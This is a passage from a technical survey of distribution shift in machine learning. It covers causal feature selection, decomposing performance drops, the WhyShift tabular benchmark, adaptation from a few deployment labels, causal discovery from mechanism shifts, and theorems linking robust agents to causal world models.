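
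Reddy and colleagues compared the same groups of inputs on datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used. The table gives the average accuracy on new groups.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
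| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal inputs are clearly worst. The other two columns are close, with the arguably causal inputs slightly ahead for three of the five methods. IRM and REx do badly with every set of inputs. These figures average over randomly chosen training settings, which may disadvantage methods that need careful tuning.

The evidence that hidden causes explain this pattern is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) in eight datasets, using the mutual information between each part of the distribution and the environment. They found all four changes in every dataset, as would happen if a hidden cause shifted, but several ordinary shifts at once would produce the same result. Their values for the change in P(Y|X) also can't be right in seven of the eight datasets. Those values are about 2,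 but the labels are binary, and the mutual information between a binary label and anything else is at most 1 bit.

They also argue that a model should learn a separate relation for each environment instead of a single stable one. Their proof relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if the inputs are exactly as informative about the label in the pooled data as within the environments. Hidden causes can easily break this condition, since a trend in every hospital may vanish when the hospitals' data are pooled. The general claim is therefore unproven, although environment-specific information did help in their simulations.

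### What advocates of causal features can reply

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 16 tasks never tested the theory, because the theory predicts stability given all the causes of the label, and Nastl and Hardt could use only the recorded ones. The paper examines the three datasets with the largest gaps in accuracy between models using causal inputs and models using all inputs. Many of the inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the label, while many non-causal inputs had almost none. With such data, a model that uses all the inputs should be more accurate than one that uses only those labelled causal.

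This reply protects the theory but makes it less useful. If the recorded causes are rarely complete, an analyst who knows that an input is a cause can conclude little about whether its relation to the label will last. The plots are also hard to interpret, since the label's relation to one cause can change just because another cause has become more common.

Machlanski and colleagues simulate a shift in which some coefficients change sign between training and testing. Using all inputs works better without the sign change, and using only the "causal" input works better with it. But they calculate the label from the supposedly non-causal inputs too, so strictly these are causes whose effect has changed. The simulation therefore supports choosing stable inputs rather than choosing causes.

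Another reply is that the benchmarks may be unsuitable. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a dataset can reveal that a model relies on unstable correlations. Under these conditions, models that are more accurate on the training population should not also tend to be more accurate on the new one. In most leading benchmarks, models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, which suggests that the benchmarks' unstable correlations never change enough to cause harm. In the linear example, this would correspond to γ staying above 0.38.

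Average accuracy over a whole test set may also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of standard test sets on which models that were more accurate on the training population did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples. Their method searches for such subsets, so finding them is less surprising than it would be in groups chosen beforehand, but subsets that large are hard to dismiss.

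Other results are consistent with the idea that stable predictors mainly protect against severe changes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that its method was only competitive with others on average but had the best accuracy in the worst environment. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), methods of this kind clearly beat ordinary training only when an artificial correlation was extreme and then reversed. In that case, ordinary models did worse than chance, and the specialised methods, though better, were still far less accurate than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

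Nastl and Hardt respond that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which these methods succeed, and they name two candidates. One is a model of pneumonia deaths, intended to find patients who could safely stay at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Asthma may well be a cause of death, but part of its effect runs through the treatment, which would change if these patients stayed at home. The invariant set would therefore have to include the treatment, and if no patients with asthma received ordinary care, the records cannot be used to estimate their risk of death without intensive care.

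The other candidate is a set of intensive-care records from a hospital that replaced its information system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change. Accuracy remained surprisingly steady when researchers used medical knowledge to group different measurements of the same bodily quantity before training.

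## Finding out which shift has occurred, and how common each is

Nastl and Hardt suggested that using all inputs works well because the groups in their 16 tasks may be reweighted versions of one another. An analyst cannot check this from unlabelled inputs alone, but a modest number of deployment labels can help. Even if there are too few labels to train a new model, they may be enough to measure how much of a drop in performance comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from a change in P(Y|X).

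### Splitting a performance drop into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether people are employed. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because the state has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict, or because similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states.

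To separate these explanations, they compare the average loss at each input x, written R_P(x) in training and R_Q(x) in deployment. The comparison only makes sense for inputs that occur in both populations. They therefore define a shared input distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

S(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

The change in risk is then the sum of three terms:

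1. the average of R_P under S, minus the average of R_P under P
2. the average of R_Q − R_P under S
3. the average of R_Q under Q, minus the average of R_Q under S

Only the input distribution changes in the first and third terms, and only P(Y|X) changes in the second.

The analyst estimates the terms by pooling equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier estimates c(x), the probability that input x came from deployment. Weighting training examples by c(x) and deployment examples by 1 − c(x) makes both samples resemble S. No weight exceeds 1 before rescaling, so rare inputs cannot dominate the average as they can in ordinary importance weighting.

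Suppose the clinic calls everyone healthy and the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 50%. The clinic then obtains some diagnoses. Under S, 36% of patients cough. The table splits the change in the error rate, in percentage points, for each of the three events that could have caused the rise in coughing.

| | Referrals | Outbreak | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, from training to shared | +2.9 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
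| P(Y\|X), on shared inputs | 0 | +28.9 | −4.6 |
| Inputs, from shared to deployment | +3.8 | +8.1 | +1.6 |
| Total change in error rate | +6.7 | +40.0 | 0 |

The error rate stays at 10% in the smoke, so a clinic that monitored only errors would not notice the shift. The decomposition shows that more patients cough but a coughing patient is less likely to be ill, and the effects of these two changes on the error rate cancel.

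Cai and colleagues suggest that reweighting the training data may help if the first term is large. A large second term may call for new labels or different inputs, and a large third term for labelled examples of the inputs that were rare in training. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong describes two checks in which the researchers created the shift themselves. When they trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on everyone, the drop appeared in the third term. When young people were merely overrepresented in training, a substantial part of the drop moved to the first term.

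The boundary between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The third term also depends on P(Y|X) in deployment, so it differs between the clinic's three events even though the inputs change identically. The choice of S seems to matter less. Making S proportional to the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) would change the outbreak's second term from 28.9 to 28.2 points, and Cai and colleagues found that the choice did not affect their qualitative conclusions much.

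### What a change in P(Y|X) means causally

In the outbreak, the second term accounts for most of the drop, even though ill patients and healthy patients each cough as often as before. A large second term therefore does not prove a mechanism shift. It can also result from target shift, a hidden common cause, a new measuring instrument or selection into the sample.

Cai and colleagues let the analyst condition on any other variable instead of X, including the label. Splitting the outbreak's 40 points by label attributes all of them to the change in prevalence. The splits by X and by label are both arithmetically correct, but only the split by label matches how the outbreak happened.

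The second term can also be near zero when P(Y|X) has changed. If illness became more common among coughing patients and rarer among the others, the two effects on the error rate could cancel. For a given model, the decomposition measures only changes in P(Y|X) that affect its average loss.

### Replacing one mechanism at a time

A causal graph determines which factorisation to use. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and record how the quantity of interest changes at each step. Their examples include a retailer that wants to know why its average stock level fell. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to a model's performance.

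In the earlier deployment with both an outbreak and smoke, the prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, and the cough rate among healthy patients rises from 20% to 50%. The clinic classifies coughing patients as ill.

| Mechanisms taken from deployment | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Prevalence | 20% |
| Cough | 47% |
| Prevalence and cough | 41% |

Replacing the prevalence first changes nothing, but replacing it after the cough mechanism lowers the error rate by 6 points. To remove this dependence on order, both methods use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. Here the prevalence contributes −3 points and the cough mechanism +24, which add up to the total rise of 21. With n mechanisms there are 2ⁿ combinations to evaluate, so larger graphs require approximations.

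A mechanism can change a lot without harming the model. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change in the whole joint distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into one term per mechanism without averaging over orders. In this example the terms are almost equal, 0.154 for the prevalence and 0.156 for the cough, but only the change in the cough, caused by the smoke, has made the clinic's rule worse.

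Nobody has data from a world with the smoke but no outbreak. To estimate the error rate in such a world, Zhang, Singh and colleagues weight the training examples by the ratio of the new mechanism to the old one, multiplying the ratios if they replace several. This requires overlap for every mechanism. They also assume that the mechanisms shift independently, that the analyst knows the graph, and that the data include every variable in it.

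The attribution depends heavily on the causal graph. If an analyst wrongly believed that coughing causes the disease, the same calculation would attribute 18.4 of the 21 points to coughs becoming more common and 2.6 to a change in how the disease depends on them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues construct a linear example in which a model's performance changes by the same amount whether the label causes the input or the reverse. The method therefore takes the causal direction as given and cannot test it.

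Missing variables cause a similar problem. In the earlier smoking example, an analyst with no record of who smokes would attribute the shift partly to a change in prevalence and partly to a change in the cough mechanism, although neither changed among smokers or non-smokers.

Later methods still depend on the graph. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) aims to make the estimates less vulnerable to errors in the fitted models, but it assumes that the same graph describes both samples. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) also describes a correct graph as the starting point for the Shapley method. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes a descriptive alternative, a map from points in the old distribution to points in the new one. The map shows which features have moved, but different mechanisms could have produced the same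 movement.

For systems already in use, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes swapping mechanisms between time windows, such as last week and this week. A simple first check is to look for a variable that changed while its direct causes stayed stable, because its own mechanism has probably changed. In the sepsis example, if recorded vital signs changed but the patients' condition did not, the monitors would be the likely source.

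### The WhyShift study

The largest attempt to measure how often changes in P(Y|X) are responsible for drops in accuracy is WhyShift, a collection of shifts in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), using five datasets. Three use US census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, whether they have public health insurance, and whether they have moved home in the past year. The other two are used to predict the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. They trained 22 kinds of algorithm in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly training in one state or city and testing in another, and applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to the drops in accuracy.

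Liu and colleagues found changes in P(Y|X) to be the most prevalent kind of shift. It is safe to say that these changes accounted for most of the accuracy drop in a large majority of the pairs with large drops, but the exact share is uncertain. They report 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In one place they attribute the drop mainly to P(Y|X) in 80% of these pairs, and in another they report that P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. The second figure cannot be a share of 169 pairs, because 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The number of pairs with large drops was probably smaller than 169, because the six natural settings in the main study contain exactly 169 possible pairs in total, including those without large drops.

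Which shift causes most of the drop also depends on the type of comparison. *WhyShift*, the software documentation by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), lists results for a longer set of pairs with drops above five points. Changes in P(Y|X) accounted for most of the drop in 255 of 283 census comparisons between states. They also did in all seven comparisons for accident models trained in Texas, but changes in the inputs accounted for most of the drop in 13 of 18 comparisons for accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota. Changes in the inputs were also mainly responsible in all four comparisons of insurance coverage in 2010 with later years. Many of these pairs share a training state or a task, so the 283 comparisons provide much less evidence than 283 independent ones would.

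All these counts leave out pairs with small drops, so they describe what usually causes a substantial failure on such data, not how often P(Y|X) changes. Nastl and Hardt's results are compatible with these counts, since using every input can still give the highest accuracy when P(Y|X) has changed. This happened in the linear example when the link to the unstable input weakened only moderately.

### Training accuracy as a guide to deployment accuracy

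For each pair, Liu and colleagues plotted deployment accuracy against training accuracy for all the configurations. If the points lie close to a line, picking the model that does best in training is a reasonable strategy. R² measures how well a line fits the points, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect fit.

| Task and change | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
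| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income in California, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

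The fit is clearly better in the last two rows, where the inputs account for most of the drop. (Liu and colleagues created the last shift by changing the mix of ages.) Among the other five, a larger share of the drop from P(Y|X) does not go with a worse fit, and the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit. The table illustrates a contrast but cannot establish a general rule, because Liu and colleagues chose these seven pairs to represent different kinds of shift.

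They also found no algorithm that was consistently robust. Ensembles of decision trees were competitive in deployment in six of the seven settings, but lost about as much accuracy as other methods. They seem to have done well only because they fitted the training population better. Distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case within a chosen set of distributions, ranked high in some settings and low in others.

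*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers 15 tabular tasks in areas such as health, finance and education. It finds a linear trend between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the deployment distribution, and that the gap between them is strongly related to the change in the label distribution.

Given that second finding, some of the drops that Liu and colleagues attribute to P(Y|X) in WhyShift could reflect target shift. Target shift also changes P(Y|X), but an analyst can correct for it without deployment labels. A decomposition by inputs cannot show how many of the drops come from target shift.

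### Targeted labels and a missing variable

Liu and colleagues trained an income model on 20,000 Californians, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. To find out where P(Y|X) differed, they fitted one model to Californian labels and another to Puerto Rican labels, weighting both samples to the shared input distribution. They then trained a small decision tree to predict how much the two models disagreed. The disagreement was large for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

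Liu and colleagues used this result in two ways. They first added labelled records for 250 Puerto Ricans to the training data, drawn either at random or from the group the tree had identified. For the five types of model they tested, labels from the identified group were more effective. This is a promising use of a small labelling budget, but the analyst already needs deployment labels to find the group, and Liu and colleagues had 4,000 of them.

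They also reasoned that jobs in this group depend on communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. The income dataset did not include language, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the drop from California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The new variable did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

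They conjecture that changes in P(Y|X) are so common in tabular data because variables are missing. Namkoong offers a similar explanation for the employment model, which left out education even though education affects employment.

The Puerto Rican result fits this explanation but does not establish it. Incomes there could be lower for reasons unrelated to language. English proficiency would still distinguish many Puerto Ricans from most Californians, and if Californians with limited English also earn less, the model would learn to predict lower incomes for both groups. Its accuracy would improve even if language had no effect on pay in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic vignette rather than a rigorous analysis.

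It is also too easy to attribute every shift to a missing variable, because any two places differ in something, such as the cost of living or a local law. Recording that variable helps only if it also varies within the training data. If every Californian in the sample faced the same law, no model trained on them could learn what happens under a different one. The analyst would then need labels from elsewhere or outside knowledge of the law's effect. One successful variable and one unsuccessful transfer to South Dakota are too little evidence to tell how many of the WhyShift drops better records would remove.

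### Images, text and repeated experiments

Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to change less in vision and language. Pixels and words often contain most of the information needed for the label, and people usually assign the label by looking at the input. The argument is plausible, but WhyShift contains no images or text to test it on. It also applies less well when labels come from other sources, such as biopsies, or when annotators follow different guidelines.

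Even where the argument holds, importance weighting may fail because two collections of photographs barely overlap. A network also predicts from learned features, and the relation between those features and the label can change even if the relation between the full image and the label does not. Cai and colleagues point out that their decomposition can use these features instead of the original input. A large second term would then indicate such a change.

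Repeated experiments provide evidence from outside machine learning. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses in social science and psychology. Sites followed the same protocol as closely as they could. For each pair of sites, the researchers predicted the effect at the second site using the full results from the first but only participants' characteristics, such as age, gender and education, from the second.

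Prediction intervals based on reweighting contained the second site's estimate less often than intended, so covariate shift alone did not explain the differences between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

However, after putting both on a standardised scale, they found that the change in the conditional distribution was often smaller than the change in the inputs. This is consistent with WhyShift, which measures how much each change reduces accuracy, because changes of similar size can have very different effects on performance, as the clinic's outbreak and smoke illustrated.

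When an analyst has no outcomes from the new site, the measured shift in the inputs can therefore serve as a rough upper limit for the unseen conditional shift. Intervals built this way contained the true estimates about as often as intended and were much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst case.

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, random differences separate the sites while the random assignment of treatment stays the same. They restrict their interpretation to settings where researchers try to keep conditions constant and no one factor dominates. They give the counterexample of a study of university students followed by one of middle-aged people. The gardeners who start to wear sunscreen are another counterexample. Their inputs don't change, so a limit based on those inputs would wrongly rule out any change in how often they burn.

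## What interventions and new labels add

Asking a few dozen gardeners whether they burned could reveal a change that their inputs don't show. Interventions can also reveal what the inputs don't show, though researchers use "intervention" to mean three different things.

| What people call an intervention | Example | What the analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A shift described as a replaced mechanism | A second hospital uses different monitors | Which parts of the training distribution still apply, if it is known which mechanism changed |
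| An experiment | A clinic gives a cough suppressant to randomly chosen patients | Which variables respond, and so which way the arrows point |
| A practical step | Staff connect patients to both kinds of monitor, or start recording who smokes | The missing quantity itself, such as an offset of 0.5 |

One event can belong in more than one row. Butler and colleagues imagine a health service that widens its lung-cancer screening, so doctors find some tumours before patients have lost much weight. This practical step by the service is also a shift for a model trained on older records, represented by an arrow from the domain node to weight loss. Measuring how much the relation between cancer and weight loss has changed requires new data.

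### A hundred new diagnoses

When half of the clinic's patients cough, the share of coughing patients who are ill depends on whether the cause is referrals, an outbreak or smoke. If the clinic tests a random sample of n coughing patients and the true share is p, the estimated share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Cause | Coughing patients who are ill | Standard error, 10 labels | Standard error, 100 labels |
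|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 30.8% | 14.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Outbreak | 80% | 12.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Smoke | 16% | 11.6 points | 3.7 points |

Ten labels are usually enough to recognise the outbreak, but telling referrals from smoke takes about 100. If the clinic then concludes that the cause is smoke when 22 or fewer of the labelled patients are ill, and referrals when 23 or more are, it will be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever of the two is the true cause.

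Estimating the share of coughing patients who are ill requires no causal assumption, but the estimate doesn't identify what caused the shift. A smaller outbreak combined with some smoke, with a prevalence of 19% and a cough rate of 43% among healthy patients, would also result in 31% of coughing patients being ill. In that case, 8% of patients who don't cough would be ill, compared with 3% under referrals. Detecting that difference would take a few hundred more labels.

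The new labels must also come from a random sample. If doctors test only the patients they are worried about, the estimate will be too high. The labels must also mean the same as the old ones. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

### Choosing among candidate predictors

With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are more than a million kinds of patient, and no clinic can test 100 of each. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with plentiful training data and few deployment labels. They use causal knowledge to limit the number of candidate predictors, each of which uses a set of inputs that might be invariant, and then use the deployment labels to choose among them.

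In the example, Y is the sum of two causes, X1 and X2, and noise. X3 and X4 are symptoms, each equal to Y plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In deployment, X1, X2 and X3 each shift up by t, while the mechanism of X4 stays the same. The table gives the mean squared error in deployment.

| Inputs used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
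| X1, X2 and X4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

If two training environments differ only in X1, invariant causal prediction returns X1 alone, which is the worst choice in every column. Kostin and colleagues instead keep all eight sets that contain X1 and use the deployment labels to choose among them.

The number of labels required depends on the margin Δ, the difference in deployment error between a candidate and the best one. With K candidates and n deployment labels, their method can rule out the worse candidates if

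Δ ≥ a constant · log(K)/n

provided that there are enough training data and that the best candidate is itself close to the best linear predictor. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest average error on the labels may require a margin of order √(log(K)/n). For a margin of 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is the difference between 100 labels and 10,000.

The method splits the deployment labels in half and proceeds in two stages:

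1. Fit a model to the first half alone, and drop every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its likely error. If no candidate is left, use the model fitted to deployment labels.
2. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that should predict nearly as well as the best of them. Drop the candidates whose predictions are far from this average, and repeat until no more drop out.

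The first stage protects against negative transfer, which means doing worse than if the training data had been ignored. It also covers cases like the gardeners' sunscreen, where the label's mechanism changes and every candidate may be poor. With d inputs, a model fitted only to deployment labels needs about d/ε of them to reach an excess risk of ε. If the margins are large and one candidate is very accurate, the number of deployment labels the new method needs grows roughly in proportion to d and does not depend on ε.

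Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two candidates. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then even with unlimited training data, every algorithm has some problem on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with at least a fixed probability. The dependence on 1/Δ is therefore unavoidable, but they leave open whether the log(K) factor is too. Candidates that are hard to tell apart perform almost equally well, so choosing the wrong one adds little risk. In the example with t = 1.2, using all four inputs beats the best invariant set by only 0.007, and choosing reliably between them would take on the order of 150 labels.

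In simulations of this example, four labels were enough when the shift was small or very large. For intermediate shifts, the method did worse than the best invariant set, especially when it had many candidates. Eight labels made the errors much smaller.

Kostin and colleagues then used recordings from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure that contains a lamp, polarising filters and sensors. They trained on three settings and deployed in a fourth. Predictors based only on training data, including invariant causal prediction, had the highest errors. The new method had low error with few labels, and as the number of labels increased, it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error. On photographs from inside the tunnel, with 21 candidates, picking the lowest error did worse than using the deployment labels alone, but the new method did not.

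A third test, on the activity of ten genes, involved little causal knowledge. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs, so the candidates were all 512 subsets of the other nine genes. Only 62 examples were available for measuring the final error.

More causal knowledge does not always shorten the list. Kostin and colleagues construct a case where the graph is known and only one input's mechanism can change, yet any list guaranteed to contain the best subset must include more than half of all subsets. Users of the method must also set two constants. In the experiments, Kostin and colleagues chose them by a rule of thumb that does not guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

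### Adding background knowledge to a few labels

In an earlier study, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a language model's general knowledge instead of a graph. They wrote out each row of census data as sentences and had a language model convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from one US state, then adjusted it with labelled data for 32 people from another. They reasoned that the embedding might make up for missing variables, which the WhyShift researchers suspected were behind many changes in P(Y|X).

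They tested 7,650 pairs of states across three tasks and counted how often each method beat all the others by more than one percentage point.

| Task | Embeddings, no adjustment | Embeddings, adjusted with 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

On the insurance task, adjustment improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. The gain was larger where P(Y|X) had changed more. Both versions used another 32 deployment labels to choose settings, so the first column does not show how embeddings perform without labels.

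Zeng and colleagues did not show that the embeddings worked by replacing missing variables. For their comparison with prompting a language model directly, they used GPT-4o mini, which is far behind current models. More recent table-prediction models such as TAFFY are trained to use small labelled samples. The bounds from Kostin and colleagues now provide some theory for the linear case.

### Natural shifts as experiments

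Labels from several environments can also help determine the causal graph. In a designed experiment, such as the cough suppressant experiment, the researcher knows which mechanism has changed. With natural shifts the researcher doesn't know this, but Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) show in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that researchers can still infer the direction of an arrow from these shifts if only some of the mechanisms change.

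Their argument for two variables assumes that the disease causes the cough and that either P(Y) or P(X|Y) changes, but not both. Barring exact cancellations, P(X) and P(Y|X) then both change. The causal factorisation has one changed factor and the reverse has two, so the analyst can choose the direction with fewer changes. The table applies this rule to labelled records from before and after each of the clinic's shifts.

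| Shift | Changed factors if disease → cough | Changed factors if cough → disease | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 1 | 2 | Disease causes cough |
| Smoke | 1 | 2 | Disease causes cough |
| Outbreak and smoke | 2 | 2 | None |
| Referrals | 2 | 1 | Cough causes disease |

The last conclusion is wrong because the argument does not account for selection. Referrals change who enters the data, not how the disease or the cough arises.

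For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues define a Mechanism Shift Score. For each candidate graph and each pair of environments, it counts the variables whose distribution, given their causes in that graph, differs between the two environments. No graph can score lower than the true one, although others may tie with it. The score compares pairs because every mechanism can change somewhere across the full set of environments, even if only a few change between any two. In simulations, the score recovered more of the arrows as the number of environments grew, while a method that pooled the environments revealed less about the graph.

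The rule works best if changes are neither too rare nor too common. For two variables, if each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between any two environments, the bound guarantees the right arrow with 95% probability from 26 environments. If the chance is 10% or 90%, the same guarantee requires 80 environments. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, the score reproduced most arrows of the accepted network. The test covered only the directions of the arrows, because the analysis took the network's connections as given.

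Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is necessary and hard to verify. They also assume no hidden common causes within an environment. In *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026) look for hidden common causes or selection by examining which recorded mechanisms change together. A change in a hidden common cause alters the recorded mechanisms of its direct effects, while a change in selection generally alters those of the selected variables and all their causes. If a group of variables often shifts together and includes nearly all of its members' causes, Nanavati and colleagues attribute the shifts to selection. Otherwise they suspect a hidden common cause.

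Making this distinction requires recording enough variables. The clinic records only disease and cough, and both would shift whether the cause was smoking or referrals, so the method would attribute the shift to selection in both cases. Nanavati and colleagues also assume that the underlying changes are sparse and independent.

Sparsity here means that few mechanisms change, so counting changed variables can mislead an analyst. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) shows that a change to one gene's mechanism can alter the average activity of many genes downstream. Very small changes matter little in practice because no test will find them, so *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) proposes assuming only that changes with non-negligible effects are sparse.

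Other changes have no visible effect because of the form of a mechanism. The simulations in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) include mechanisms that level off. Once a shift in one cause has pushed such a mechanism onto its flat part, shifts in the other causes no longer change the label, and the data cannot identify all of the label's causes.

Stronger assumptions about the equations can replace sparsity. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes BackShift, a method for linear systems in which each environment only adds shifts to the variables. A hidden common cause with a constant influence contributes equally to the covariances in every environment, so subtracting one environment's covariances from another's removes that contribution. The analyst can then recover the coefficients if the added shifts vary enough.

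### What low regret under many shifts implies

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under strong conditions, a system that copes with shifts must have a causal model. They define an agent as any system that receives observations and chooses a decision, which includes a classifier. An agent's regret is the gap between the average payoff of its decisions and that of the best possible ones.

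The theorem covers local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with some function f(v), such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or reversing a yes-or-no value. It also covers mixtures, in which an intervention happens with some probability, and shifts that hide inputs from the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes the result more general, because an agent that copes without this knowledge could ignore it and still cope.

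Richens and Everitt's two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff, and that the best decision depends on how those variables are distributed. For almost all decision problems that meet these assumptions, an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

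The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent classifies the clinic's patients as healthy or ill without seeing whether they cough, and every error has a loss of 1. We tell the agent that each patient has been made ill with probability p and otherwise left alone. The share of ill patients is p + (1 − p) · 0.10, so an optimal agent switches from "healthy" to "ill" when p passes 0.444. Someone who sees only this switching point can solve for the 10% prevalence.

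To find the direction of the causal arrow, we suppress the cough in all patients who have not been made ill. If the disease causes the cough, the switching point stays at 0.444. If the cough causes the disease, only 2.7% of those patients are ill, and the switching point moves to 0.486.

Now we let the agent see the cough again and drop the suppressant. For coughing patients, the agent switches at p = 0.111, where the prevalence is 20%, so coughs are four times as common among the ill as among the healthy. For the others, it switches at p = 0.778, where the prevalence is 80%, so the absence of a cough is four times as common among the healthy as among the ill. Only cough rates of 80% among the ill and 20% among the healthy satisfy both conditions, so we have recovered the original table from the agent's decisions.

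If the agent's regret is at most δ instead of zero, the switching points are slightly off. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, though weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

The theorem implies that a domain adaptation algorithm able to handle every shift in inputs and labels must, in effect, determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Without further assumptions, the training distribution alone does not determine the causal direction, so no amount of training data from one population can guarantee success.

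Later papers relax some of the conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals in one environment. It also suggests that agents need more causal knowledge to cope with changes to the environment than to cope with new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends that theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, although the model recovered from random choices is less accurate.

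*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also notes that this approach is limited because earlier proofs recover the model by varying an explicit description of the task or shift, which the agent receives as input. An agent without that input must infer its situation from experience, so any model of the environment has to be in its memory.

None of this shows that an existing system has a causal model. The theorem applies only to agents with low regret under changes to every relevant variable, including variables they never observe, and it is not evidence that any current system meets this condition. It also does not establish where a model would be stored. Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that one could calculate the model from the agent's decisions under enough known interventions. They also point out that training cannot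 produce the model if the training data do not identify it.

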